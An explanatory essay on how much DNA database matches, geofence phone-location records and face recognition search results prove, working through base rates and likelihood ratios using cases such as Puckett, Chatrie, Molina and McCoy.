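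We can check the 40% by counting. If 1,000 crimes like this one were each followed by a search of 338,000 profiles, about 611 searches would return nobody, 77 would return several people, and 312 would return exactly one. In those 312 cases, the person found would be the source in 124 (about 40%) and innocent in 188.

Storvik and Egeland use the same distinction to answer the argument from repeated coin tosses. An innocent person is the only match in 188 of the 1,000 searches, or 19%, but most of the 1,000 searches lead to no trial. Among the 312 that produce a single suspect, the suspect is innocent in 60% of cases.

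The main danger is combining one side's likelihood ratio with the other side's prior odds, which gives wildly wrong results. Multiplying Stockmarr's 3.25 by prior odds of 1 to 1,999,999 would give Puckett about a 1 in 600,000 chance of being the source. Multiplying 1.1 million by the prior odds that the source is in the database would put the odds that he is the source at more than 200,000 to 1.

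The same distinction explains a result that Donnelly and Friedman call bizarre. When np is greater than 1, Stockmarr's ratio falls below 1, so a match seems to count in the suspect's favour. Suppose 20,000 of 30,000 possible culprits are in the database and p is 1 in 10,000. If the source were in the database, we would expect about three matches, one from the source and two by coincidence. Finding only one match therefore lowers the probability that the source is in the database from 67% to 50%, but it raises the probability that the matching man is the source from 1 in 30,000 to 50%.

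Because the mathematics does not favour either ratio, *DNA database matches* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on what the investigators asked and what they know about the matching person. Slooten and Meester point out that an expert who wants to leave prior probabilities to the court may find that the likelihood ratio already includes them. Stockmarr's 1/(np) assumes that everyone in the database was equally likely to be the source, and Balding and Donnelly's exact ratio depends on N. Plain 1/p avoids both problems. Balding and Donnelly suggest reporting it for convenience, since it leaves out only the small increase from the search and so does not harm the defendant.

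### The other evidence about Puckett

The 40% depends heavily on the invented size of the pool. With 500,000 equally likely people, including everyone in the database, it would be 87%, and with 10 million it would be 10%. It is also doubtful that everyone in the database belongs in the pool. Many of the people in a 2004 database must have been children in 1972, or not yet born, so ruling them out does not narrow the pool. If only 100,000 of the 338,000 were possible culprits, the probability would be 37%.

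The possible culprits were not all equally likely, either. The main suspect in 1972 was Robert Baker, who had escaped from a mental hospital a month before the murder. According to Washington Monthly, he had sexually assaulted another woman four blocks away two weeks before Sylvester died, and police found a parking ticket stained with blood of Sylvester's type in his van. He died in 1978, and nobody compared his DNA with the crime sample. The judge did not let the defence mention him. If this evidence made Baker as likely to be the source as all the other 2 million people put together, the probability that Puckett was the source would fall to 23%, and Baker's would be 42%.

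The other evidence against Puckett included his 1977 convictions for raping two women and sexually assaulting a third. All three testified about attacks that resembled this one in some ways. But none of the 26 fingerprints from the apartment was his, and police could not place him in the neighbourhood that day. If all this, taken together, made him 50 times as likely to be the source as an average member of the pool, his probability would rise from 23% to 94%, even with Baker in the calculation. The factor of 50 is a guess, but it shows that the other evidence mattered far more than the choice between the two ratios.

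### Larger databases and several matches

Stockmarr's ratio helps someone who runs a database judge how often its single matches are correct. Slooten and Meester show that adding people to a database can make its single matches less reliable on average, when the new people add many chances of a coincidental match but are unlikely to include the culprit.

Suppose California had added another 338,000 people to its database, each only a tenth as likely as Puckett to be the source. Across all searches that returned one person, that person would be the source 27% of the time, down from 40%. But that average no longer applies once we know who matched. A single match to one of the original 338,000 would still have a 40% chance of being right, while a single match to one of the new people would have only a 6% chance.

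Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, tries to settle the dispute by arguing that Balding is right when the expected number of chance matches (np) is far below 1, as with complete DNA profiles, and Stockmarr is right when it is 1 or more, as in systems that screen people on many attributes at once. But the two approaches agree in both cases. In the example with 20,000 profiles, np is 2, and both put the probability at 50%.

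Pollanen goes wrong by using prior odds of about 1 in n. This treats the searched set as the whole relevant pool and ignores the fact that nobody else in it matched. Pollanen's formula would give a 76% probability that Puckett was the source. If the source were certain to be in the database, a single match should make that probability 100%, and if there were 2 million possible sources, it should be 40%. The 76% would be correct if the source were certain to be in the database and police had checked only Puckett's profile.

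He is right, however, that a match means little when coincidences are common. A search will then usually return several people, as face searches do when they list the closest faces in a gallery. If k people match and everyone in the pool was equally likely to be the source before the search, each match has a probability of 1/(k + (N − n)p) of being the source.

*Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) puts the number of convicted felons in the US national database at roughly 14 million. Searching that many people for the profile in the Sylvester case would produce about 13 coincidental matches. If 13 people matched and the pool held 20 million, each would have about a 5% chance of being the source. An investigator who knew about only one of the 13 matches would greatly overestimate the evidence against that person.

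### Matching pairs in Arizona

Puckett's lawyers also wanted to tell the jury about matches within Arizona's DNA database. Kathryn Troyer, a state employee, had compared its roughly 65,000 profiles with one another and found 122 pairs that matched at nine of the 13 markers. *The value of cold-hits in DNA identification (2)* adds that 20 pairs matched at ten. Washington Monthly calls the 122 pairs "all but impossible" if the FBI's figures for the rarity of profiles are correct.

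These results are possible because the search was very different from a police search. *Empirical testing of DNA match probabilities* compares it to the birthday problem. If you are in a group of 23 people, the chance that anyone shares your birthday is only about 6%, but the chance that any two people in the group share a birthday is better than even, because there are 253 pairs and any shared date counts.

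The same paper reports that one nine-marker profile shared by two men in the database had an estimated frequency of 1 in 754 million among Caucasians. If police searched the 65,000 profiles for that one profile, they would have about a 1 in 11,600 chance of finding an innocent person who had it. Troyer's search instead compared everyone with everyone else, which makes 2.1 billion pairs, and each pair could match on any of the 715 possible sets of nine markers out of 13. That gave about 1.5 trillion opportunities for a match, and the 122 matches found work out to about 1 in 12 billion. If every nine-marker profile had a frequency of 1 in 754 million, we should expect about 2,000 matches.

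So the Arizona pairs do not show that the FBI's figures are badly wrong, but they do not confirm them either, because the database may include relatives, whose DNA profiles tend to be more alike than those of strangers. The biologist Laurence Mueller objected that the FBI had based its estimates on samples of only a few hundred people. In 2009 dozens of scientists asked the FBI to let researchers study its own database, which would have allowed a better test. According to Washington Monthly, the bureau had refused such requests, citing privacy and the burden on its computers.

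The relevant probability for a defendant is the chance that an innocent person would match the crime sample. The chance that some two people in a database have similar profiles is much higher and has little to do with the case. The Arizona pairs also differed at other markers, so a complete crime profile would have distinguished them.

A match to a partial profile may not be strong enough to overcome low prior odds. In 2004, police investigating burglaries in Chicago searched Illinois's database for a profile with only six markers and found Diane Myers, who had been in jail when the burglaries took place. Her alibi reduced her prior odds almost to zero, too low for any likelihood ratio from six markers to offset.

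### Laboratory mistakes and relatives

A match probability such as 1 in a trillion accounts only for coincidental matches between unrelated people. The laboratory might also report a match by mistake, perhaps because of contamination, swapped samples or a misread stain. If an innocent suspect has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being reported as a match by mistake, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100,000, however rare the profile is. Testing more markers would reduce the chance of coincidence but would not remove this limit.

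For an error in a database search to implicate a suspect, it has to produce a match to that particular person. Donnelly and Friedman compare this with a lottery. The announcer may occasionally misread the winning number, but an announcement that your ticket has won is still strong evidence that it has, because a misreading could have produced any of the other numbers.

For example, suppose mistakes cause 1 search in 1,000 to return a single innocent person, and each of the 338,000 people in the database is equally likely to be that person. The chance that a mistake would pick out a particular person in the database is then 1 in 338 million. If the profile has a chance-match probability of 1 in a trillion and there are again 2 million possible sources, coincidence alone would leave about a 1 in 600,000 chance that the matching person is not the source. Allowing for mistakes raises that chance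 to about 1 in 200. The match is still strong evidence, but most of the remaining doubt comes from possible mistakes, which the 1 in a trillion figure does not include.

Someone whose sample was in the laboratory at the same time as the crime sample has a higher risk of a false match through contamination. Donnelly and Friedman expect such mistakes to be less common in database searches than in ordinary cases, because laboratories usually analyse the two samples at different times and often in different places. The weight of a match depends on the chance of the particular mistakes that could have produced it, which varies from case to case.

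A second test can rule out some errors. Puckett gave police a new sample, which also matched, so a mix-up in his database record could not explain the result. But retesting the suspect cannot correct a misreading of the crime sample. The crime sample also contained some of Sylvester's DNA, and the laboratory had to use inconclusive readings at two markers to reach the minimum that California required for a search. Testing used up the sample, so the defence could not check the readings.

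The tiny match probabilities also don't apply to relatives. Two full siblings have a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting the same pair of gene copies at any one marker. At 13 independently inherited markers, a brother of the true source therefore has at least a 1 in 67 million chance of matching, even if a stranger's chance is 1 in a trillion. In the calculation, an untested brother counts as at least about 15,000 strangers. An identical twin should match at every marker, so standard DNA tests cannot show which twin left the stain.

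A brother is much more likely to match a partial profile than a full one, but more strangers would match it too. At six markers, the chance that a brother matches is at least 1 in 4,096. If Puckett had an untested brother, he would be as likely to match as at least 270 strangers combined, which hardly matters among 1,662,000 unchecked people. The possibility of a brother would matter a great deal if other evidence pointed to him, and police would then need to test him too.

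## Weighing a phone's presence near a crime

A phone's presence near a crime is much weaker evidence than a full DNA match, because dozens of people may pass the same street corner in an hour, while few, if any, share a complete DNA profile. It is also evidence only of where the phone was, and its owner may have been somewhere else.

Police use of this evidence grew quickly. The U.S. Supreme Court says that Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. According to *Navigating the Terrain of Geofence Warrants* (2024), geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all warrants Google received. Google changed how it stores the data in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer these warrants. The same reasoning still applies to any other location records that police search.

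### From 19 phones to three names

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man in a fisherman's hat and a traffic vest walked into a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, showed a gun, and left with $195,000. *United States v. Chatrie* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, gives the fullest account of the search for him. Detective Hylton first followed two leads. A woman said the robber was her ex-boyfriend, and an employee at another branch reported a man who wore a traffic vest and drove a blue Buick, like the car the robber may have used. Hylton ruled out both men. About three weeks after the robbery, with no leads left, he obtained a geofence warrant.

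The data came from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes if the user had switched it on. The geofence, a circle with a 150-metre radius, covered 17.5 acres, including a church next to the credit union. The search had three steps:

1. Google listed every device that its records placed inside the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m., without names. There were 19 devices, with 210 recorded positions.
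2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied their movements from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., both inside and outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google gave the names of the account holders.

The warrant contained almost no guidance on how police should choose among the devices. Hylton at first asked for the movements and names of all 19 users, although he thought nine of the devices were more likely to be involved. He shortened the list only after Google's staff objected. One of the three names was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area immediately afterwards.

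### Why a listed phone does not start at 1 in 19

The robber's phone may not be among the 19 on the list, so giving each a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of being that phone would treat the list as the whole pool of relevant phones when it may not be.

We can make a rough estimate of the chance that Google had logged him. The district court found that about a third of active Google users had Location History switched on, and the Supreme Court cites a survey in which 91% of Americans owned a smartphone. Multiplying the two gives 30%. The 19 phones therefore share a 30% chance between them, and each starts at 0.30 ÷ 19, or about 1.6%. The other 70% belongs to people who are not on the list. (Finding 19 phones does not change the 30% unless we also know how many phones are usually there.)

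The true figure could well be higher. The Supreme Court thought the government had overstated how many people do not use Location History, because its count seemed to include users in countries where the service is illegal. If two thirds of the relevant users had it switched on and the robber certainly had a phone, each listed phone would start with a 3.5% chance of being the robber's.

The robber appeared to be talking on a phone in the security footage, but the footage could not show whether the phone was logging its position with Google. If we assumed beforehand that he was as likely as anyone else to be carrying a smartphone, the footage raises the chance that Google logged him only slightly, from 30% to 33%. If we instead thought it as likely as not that a careful robber would leave his phone behind, the footage raises the chance more, from about 15% to 33%.

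If a million people could have robbed the credit union, appearing on the list raises a phone owner's probability of being the robber from 1 in a million to about 1 in 63, or 1.6%. The list is therefore a good place to look for a suspect, although nearly everyone on it must be innocent.

### Routes and routine reasons to be there

Police narrowed the list by comparing each phone's movements with what they knew about the robbery. How much a fitting route proves depends on how rarely an innocent phone would follow one. Suppose that exactly one of the 19 phones fits, and that the robber's phone would be certain to fit if it were on the list. Call the chance that the robber's phone is on the list c, and the chance that an innocent phone on the list would fit q. The probability that the fitting phone is the robber's is then:

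c / [c + (1 − c) × 19 × q]

| Chance that an innocent listed phone would fit (q) | If c is 30% | If c is 67% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 51% |
| 1 in 19 | 30% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 69% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 99% |

In the second row, we would expect one innocent phone in 19 to fit anyway, so finding one that fits does not make it any more likely that the robber is on the list.

For the same reason, shortening a list does not by itself make it more likely to contain the culprit. If police always keep the three most suspicious of 19 phones, they will name three people even when everyone on the list is innocent. At best, those three share the full list's 30% chance of including the robber, or 10% each, which leaves a 70% chance that the robber is none of them. To justify a higher probability, police need to know that few innocent people's phones would have looked as suspicious as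 these.

For Chatrie's phone, that means asking how many innocent people arrive ten minutes before a given moment and leave for a residential area just after it. Someone running an errand at the credit union or collecting a child from the church might do that. Data on phone movements there at the same hour on other weekdays would help to estimate this, but collecting it would mean searching more innocent people's records.

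Many phones in a geofence belong to people with a routine reason to be there. Google told the Supreme Court that geofences commonly cover homes, hotels and places of worship. Police can rule some of these people out. Suppose the footage had shown that six of the 19 phones belonged to staff and customers whom the robber forced to the floor. The other 13 would then share the 30%, and each would start at 2.3%.

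Police can't rule out everyone this way, but they can still give people different weights. Someone who is at home inside the circle on four afternoons out of five has an 80% chance of being there if innocent, so finding that person's phone there has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.25. For someone who spends one hour in 1,000 there, the ratio could be as high as 1,000. An analyst who starts from the list of 19 has already counted the phones' presence and shouldn't multiply by these ratios again. But the ratios are a reason to divide the 30% unequally, giving the resident a smaller share unless other evidence points to him.

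In a brief supporting Chatrie, the Innocence Project (2026), a nonprofit that works to free wrongly convicted people, describes a Minnesota man who became a person of interest because a geofence search placed him within 170 feet of a burglary. He thought the search might have picked him up because he drove a cab. A cab driver is more likely than most people to be near any particular crime, so being near one is weak evidence against him, though being near several linked crimes would be much stronger evidence.

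### Errors in the recorded position

All of this assumes that the phones were where Google recorded them. Google estimates a phone's position from satellite signals, Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and cell towers, then draws a circle around the estimate to show how uncertain it is. The circle may be a few metres wide or several hundred. The district court heard that Google aims for about 68% of users to be inside their circles, so even when Google meets that target, about one phone in three is outside.

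Google listed a phone whenever its estimated point fell within the geofence, however large the uncertainty circle around that point. One phone in *Chatrie* had a circle with a radius of 387 metres, more than twice that of the geofence. According to the Innocence Project, the circle included homes, a hotel, a senior living facility and two busy streets. Even if the estimated point had been at the exact centre of the geofence, there would be only about a 16% chance that the phone was inside, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction. An analyst who treats this phone as certainly inside gives it about six times too much weight.

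The list also omits any phone that was inside the geofence but whose estimated location fell outside it, which makes the list less likely to include the culprit. If Google missed one in ten of the phones inside the geofence, the 30% would fall to 27%.

The circles may also be too small. Google aims for them to contain the phone's true position 68% of the time. The Innocence Project's brief cites a 2018 study of Google's location records by Andrea Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues, which found that positions based on satellite signals were the most reliable. When those signals were unavailable, the circle contained the true position only 38% of the time on 3G networks and 33% on 2G.

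*Assessment of Android Network Positioning as an Alternate Source for Robust PNT*, published in December 2025, found much better results. It compared the positions that Android phones estimate from Wi-Fi and cell networks with their satellite positions. The error was within the stated radius 62.5% of the time when the phone was online and 66% when it was offline. The average error was still large in the offline drive, at 185 metres on a highway and 96 metres in suburban and urban areas. The test covered Android's positioning system rather than the stored Location History that police used, so it doesn't show that the older records were equally reliable. An analyst should check the radius and source of each position, which Google gave to police.

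### Jorge Molina's old phone

In March 2018, just after midnight, someone in a white Honda shot and killed Joseph Knight as he arrived home by bicycle in Avondale, Arizona. Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder* describes what followed, relying partly on the lawsuit Jorge Molina later filed against the city.

Surveillance footage showed the Honda following Knight for several blocks, but police could not read its plate. A week later, they asked Google to identify devices that had passed through the same places as the car, and Google returned four accounts. ABC15's *Suspect in Avondale homicide from March arrested* reports that the data for one device closely matched the car's movements. The device was logged in to the account of Molina, who lived about two miles from the scene and owned a white Honda.

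Someone had also used the account to search for news of the shooting. New Times reports that this was on the night of the murder, but 12News' *Avondale PD used a murder suspect's Google data to find him* says it was the next evening and quotes the search as "shootings in Avondale AZ last night". A search made before the news was out would point strongly to someone involved, but many innocent residents might have searched the following day.

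In December 2018 police arrested Molina, then 23, at work. They told him they knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been at the scene. He said that his stepfather often drove the Honda. The next morning his sister told police that two friends could confirm where he had been. Text messages and Uber receipts showed that he had gone to the cinema with both friends and then home with one of them. That friend said goodbye to him at about 12:11 a.m., and the shooting took place two miles away at 12:12.

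Police later found that Molina's stepfather had been using one of Molina's old phones, which was still logged in to Molina's accounts. Google lets several devices use one account at once, and its records did not show who was carrying them.

The geofence search may well have found the right phone, but police wrongly assumed that Molina, the account's owner, was carrying it. They took his ownership of a white Honda as confirming the location data, but his stepfather used both the car and a phone logged in to the account. The car and the location data therefore made it more likely that one of the two men was the killer, but didn't help show which. If both men were equally likely to be the killer before this evidence was considered, the probability that it was Molina could not have risen above 50%, however closely the phone had followed the car.

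According to the lawsuit, police could have noticed this before the arrest. Almost two months earlier, they had obtained records showing that the stepfather had driven the Honda without a licence. They also had Google data placing Molina's account at a retirement community in Scottsdale while he was apparently using his debit card across town. This was direct evidence that the account and its owner could be in different places.

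Molina stayed in jail even after his alibi came in, for six days in all. The lawsuit says that the day after the arrest, the detective told a prosecutor that Molina was "highly unlikely" to be the killer and recommended releasing him. Meanwhile, police issued a press release that named him as the suspect and mentioned none of the evidence in his favour. Prosecutors never charged him, but he lost his job and his car and had to leave college. In March 2019, police in California arrested the stepfather in connection with Knight's murder and an earlier one.

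In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect released in Joe Knight murder case; Avondale PD investigation continues*, an officer says that the location data, search history and other information from Google "together combined gave us probable cause" for the arrest. This evidence was good reason to investigate the household, but police needed to find out who used the phone and the car before they could single out Molina.

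### Zachary McCoy's bike rides

Zachary McCoy was carrying his phone when it passed near the scene of a burglary that police in Gainesville, Florida, were investigating. A geofence search showed the phone passing the house three times within an hour. HotHardware's *Bicyclist Becomes Robbery Suspect Due To His Android Location Data Placing Him* explains that police had only anonymous records at this stage. They then asked Google for more information about the phone, and in January 2020 Google emailed McCoy to say that police wanted information about his account.

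McCoy lived less than a mile from the house and often cycled loops around the neighbourhood. He recorded his rides with an exercise app that used Google's location services. Sophos' *Google data puts innocent man at the scene of a crime* reports that his lawyer filed a motion to block the request and that police withdrew the request. BGR reports that the same kind of location data helped to clear him by showing that he had been riding past the house for months.

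Police misinterpreted the route. Passing a house three times in an hour is unusual for most people, and if only 1 innocent phone in 100 did so, the likelihood ratio could be as high as 100. But suppose McCoy rode those loops at that hour one day in three. If he was innocent, he had a 1 in 3 chance of riding them on the day of the burglary, so the likelihood ratio for him could be no higher than 3.

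A longer record of the same phone's movements would have revealed this before police asked for a name. Getting that record would have intruded further on an anonymous person's privacy, but the Innocence Project says the police were already seeking all the data in McCoy's Google account, including his use of Gmail and YouTube.

### What police gain from the method

The case for geofence searches is strongest when police have a serious crime and no suspect. In *Chatrie*, three weeks of ordinary police work had led only to two innocent men. The evidence against Chatrie eventually included a firearm matching the robber's, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the bank teller, and his confession. Justice Alito, who dissented from the Supreme Court's decision, listed all three as possible results of the geofence search.

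This later evidence was much stronger than the location data. Suppose there was only a 10% probability that Chatrie was the robber when Google gave police his name, and that an innocent man had as much as a 1 in 10,000 chance of having money in those bands. Finding the money would raise the probability to 99.9%. A weak match can therefore lead to a very strong case if police treat it as a lead and then find evidence that does not depend on it.

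Investigators elsewhere have used geofence warrants for the same reason. In a case that reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2024), they used one in November 2018 to revive a stalled robbery investigation. Location data can also lead police to witnesses and clear people whom other evidence has wrongly implicated. Ordinary methods produce innocent suspects too, as Hylton's first two leads did, so the fair comparison is between a geofence search and what police would otherwise have done.

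We have little evidence on how that comparison would come out. The Supreme Court acknowledges "some uncertainty about how often the technique in fact works". The Innocence Project says that nobody knows how many wrongful arrests geofence searches have caused, partly because courts often seal the warrants. Chatrie's case shows that the method can work, and Molina's and McCoy's show how it can fail, but we can't estimate how often either happens from three well-known cases. We would need a representative sample of warrants, with a record of whether the culprit was on each list and what happened to everyone police named.

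### The 2026 ruling and the records that remain

In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location history from a company, even if the data cover only two hours. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, therefore applies. Six of the nine justices agreed that there had been a search, although Justice Gorsuch gave different reasons. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and left the appeals court to determine whether each step met the requirements for a warrant, including probable cause, a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime.

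The government argues that police needed probable cause to believe that Google had information that would help solve the crime. *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* recounts that the district court thought they needed it for every person in the area. In the earlier calculation, the chance that Google had logged the robber was 30%, but the chance that a particular phone was his was only 1.6%. The first figure would be higher if we included records that might identify witnesses or an accomplice. Courts do not define probable cause as a fixed percentage, so these numbers can't settle the question, but they show that the probability depends heavily on which interpretation a judge adopts.

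Justice Jackson would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because the officers chose whom to examine more closely without having to justify the choice to a magistrate. She pointed out that police had tracked three of the nine phones in the second step to private places, including homes, a school and a hospital. The Fifth Circuit had gone further in 2024, ruling that the Fourth Amendment categorically prohibits geofence warrants.

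Google now keeps Location History on users' own devices, so police who want to search by location have to get the data from other sources. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have all received geofence warrants, although a judge noted in 2025 that Google was the only company known to respond to them. A ride-hailing company would have records only of people who used its app, so the culprit would be less likely to appear in its records than in Google's.

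Police can also ask a phone company for a tower dump, which is a list of all the phones that connected to a cell tower during a certain period. Phones connect to towers whether or not their owners have switched on a location service, so the list is more likely to include the culprit. But it covers a much larger area. The Supreme Court says that cell-site records in an earlier case placed a phone within a sector of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, which is roughly 5 to 150 times the area of the geofence in *Chatrie*.

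Suppose a tower dump listed 3,000 phones and had a 90% chance of including the robber's. Before any other evidence, each phone would have a 0.03% chance of being the robber's, compared with 1.6% for each of the 19 phones on Google's list. That is about 50 times lower, even though the tower dump would be three times as likely to include the robber's phone.

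## Weighing a face recognition match

A search of DNA profiles or phone records can return no matches. But police usually set face recognition software to return the stored faces most like the probe image, however poor the resemblance, so there is a top-ranked candidate even if the culprit is not in the gallery.

### How the software ranks faces

A one-to-many search compares one probe with a whole gallery. The software finds the face in each image, and a neural network turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for two photographs of the same person. The software then compares the probe's vector with each stored vector, scores each pair for similarity, and sorts the gallery by score.

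Face recognition scores are on an arbitrary scale, so a score is uninformative until someone has measured how often photographs of two different people reach it. Grother (2026) works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large independent tests of these systems. *Face Recognition* gives the scores that four algorithms assigned to two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored the pair at 0.4118, which fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of different people would reach. A 2014 algorithm from another company gave 0.562, which about 1 in 500 such pairs would reach, and another from that year gave 2,521, which nearly half would reach.

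Police can run the search in two ways. An identification search reports only faces that score above a set threshold, and may report nobody. An investigative search has no threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the top eight, for a person to review. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in an investigative search at 100% when the culprit is not in the gallery, and only the human reviewer can then prevent a mistake.

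According to Grother, a user of Clearview AI's system who gets no result can lower the threshold and search again. In his example, a threshold of 45 returns nobody and a threshold of 42 returns two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. An investigator who hears only about the two leads will not know that a stricter search found no one.

### False positives and the size of the gallery

The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return at least one face above the threshold when the person in the probe is not in the gallery. It depends on the false match rate, which is the chance that two photographs of different people will score above the threshold. With a false match rate of f, n people in the gallery and independent comparisons:

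false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the threshold gives a false match rate of one in a million, the results are:

| People in the gallery | False positive identification rate | Average number of false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

This is why error rates for single comparisons can mislead. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* lists a false positive rate of 0.0001% (one in a million) for face recognition with good images and 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. On those figures, face recognition is a thousand times less likely to confuse two people. But a search of 10 million faces involves 10 million comparisons that could each produce a false match, while an examiner who checks one suspect's fingerprints makes only one comparison.

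Raising the threshold can make up for this. With 12 million people in the gallery, a false positive identification rate of 0.3% requires a false match rate of about 1 in 4 billion, which the best algorithms can achieve with good photographs. At that setting, the most accurate algorithm in a test with 12 million mugshots missed only 0.12% of the people it should have found, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's summary of NIST results.

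A match from such a search is strong evidence. If the culprit had an even chance of being in the gallery, a face above the threshold would have a 99.7% probability of being the culprit's. If the chance was only 5%, the probability would still be about 95%. These figures assume a probe as good as a mugshot, which police rarely get from a security camera.

### Ten false candidates and less than half a true one

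Now suppose police search 10 million faces at the lower threshold, with its false match rate of one in a million. There is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the gallery and, if he is, a 90% chance that the search finds him, so the overall chance of finding him is 45%. On average, the search returns 10 innocent people and 0.45 culprits, so each candidate has about a 4% chance of being the culprit (0.45 ÷ 10.45).

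The number of candidates changes this a little. If a search returns k people and we ignore differences in their scores, each has this probability:

0.45 / (0.45k + 5.5)

The 5.5 is the average of 10 false candidates multiplied by the 55% chance that the search did not find the culprit. With 10 candidates, each has a 4.5% chance of being the culprit, and with 20, each has a 3.1% chance. If the search returned just one person, which would be very unusual, that person's chance would be only 7.6%. An investigator who did not know the false match rate could easily mistake that result for a firm identification.

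Human review can improve these odds, although comparing unfamiliar faces is hard. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit described below, puts the average error rate of professional examiners in simulated searches at about 30%. Suppose a reviewer picks the culprit from 70% of the lists that include him and an innocent person from 30% of the lists that do not. The person picked would then be the culprit about 66% of the time, or less often if the reviewer also picks the wrong person from some lists that include the culprit.

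### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

Candidates with higher scores are more likely to be the culprit, and an analyst can measure how much more likely by using photographs of people whose identities are known:

1. Collect pairs of photographs like the pair in the case. If the probe is a blurred still and the gallery photograph is a five-year-old driving licence picture, the test pairs should be similar. Some pairs should show the same person and others two different people of the same sex, age group and ethnic background.
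2. Score all the pairs with the version of the software that police used.
3. Divide the share of same-person pairs that score close to the result in the case by the share of different-person pairs that do.

For example, if 4% of same-person pairs score between 92 and 94, but only 2 in a million different-person pairs do, a score of 93 has a likelihood ratio of 20,000. If 20 million people could have committed the crime, that score raises the probability that a particular one of them did it from 1 in 20 million to about 1 in 1,000. Estimating a rate as low as 2 in a million requires many different-person pairs, but photographs of 15,000 people provide more than 112 million.

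Every other person in the gallery also has a score, and those scores matter too. If everyone in the relevant pool was equally likely to be the culprit before the search, a candidate's probability is:

candidate's likelihood ratio / (sum of the likelihood ratios of everyone in the gallery + number of possible culprits outside it)

Each person outside the gallery counts as 1, because the search gave no information about them. The table compares two imaginary searches of a gallery that holds 10 million of the 20 million possible culprits.

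| | One candidate far ahead | Several close scores |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the top candidate | 30 million | 1.5 million |
| Next nine candidates, added together | 3 million | 9 million |
| Rest of the gallery, added together | 2 million | 4.5 million |
| Possible culprits outside the gallery | 10 million | 10 million |
| Probability that the top candidate is the culprit | 67% | 6% |

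Someone comes first in both searches, so an investigator can learn very little from rank alone. To tell the two cases apart, the investigator needs the other candidates' scores and some idea of how many possible culprits are missing from the gallery.

Scores do not always separate true matches from false ones. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, searches often ranked the right person first, but with a score too weak to distinguish from that of a false match. An innocent twin or sibling, by contrast, may get a very high score. Grother also traces some high-scoring "false" matches to records that wrongly list one person under two identities, so the software's match was correct.

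### Good photographs and police photographs

Face recognition now works very well in good conditions and in some poor ones. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, even when the probe photograph was in shadow or showed him in full profile. He concludes that a search will succeed every time if it uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Systems are still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the current leader in NIST's test with 12 million identities, says it has cut its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

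However, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that its low error rates come mainly from excellent photographs of cooperative people. The age of the stored photograph matters too, especially for anyone who was young when it was taken. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males whose stored photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. An analyst who assumes a 90% chance of finding the culprit should check that the figure fits the culprit's likely age.

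*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* tested how the quality of a probe image affects accuracy. The researchers generated 50,000 artificial faces, put 167 in a gallery, and ran 167 searches, about half of them for faces that were in the gallery. They repeated this 256 times with new samples, and varied the probes' contrast, brightness, blur, angle and resolution. With blurred or low-resolution probes, the software missed many more true matches. Surprisingly, false positives were most common when the images were close to their original quality. The researchers think this is because degrading an image lowers all its similarity scores, including those for lookalikes.

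Grother, by contrast, found that very small faces (32 by 24 pixels) and faces turned to the side produced more false matches. The experiment tested a single open-source algorithm on artificial faces, so its result may not apply to the systems police use. It isn't safe to assume, without testing the software in question, that a poor image will produce few false matches or that a match from one is always worthless.

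The effect also depends on the type of search. In the experiment, the software applied a threshold, so a search with a poor probe image often returned nobody. An investigative search would still have returned a full list. As the image gets worse, the culprit's score falls towards the lookalikes' scores, and an innocent person becomes more likely to rank first.

### Differences between groups

A single threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. For one algorithm, Grother gives a false match rate of about 1 in 24,000 for pairs of young men from eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550 for pairs from West Africa. The differences can be larger in one-to-many searches. With thresholds set for an overall false positive identification rate of 1 in 500, he highlights rates of about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for eastern European men.

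Suppose there is a 10% chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and the search would always find anyone who is. An analyst who used the overall false positive rate of 1 in 500 would calculate a 98% chance that a match is right. With each group's own rate, the chance is 99% for an eastern European man but only 64% for an East Asian woman.

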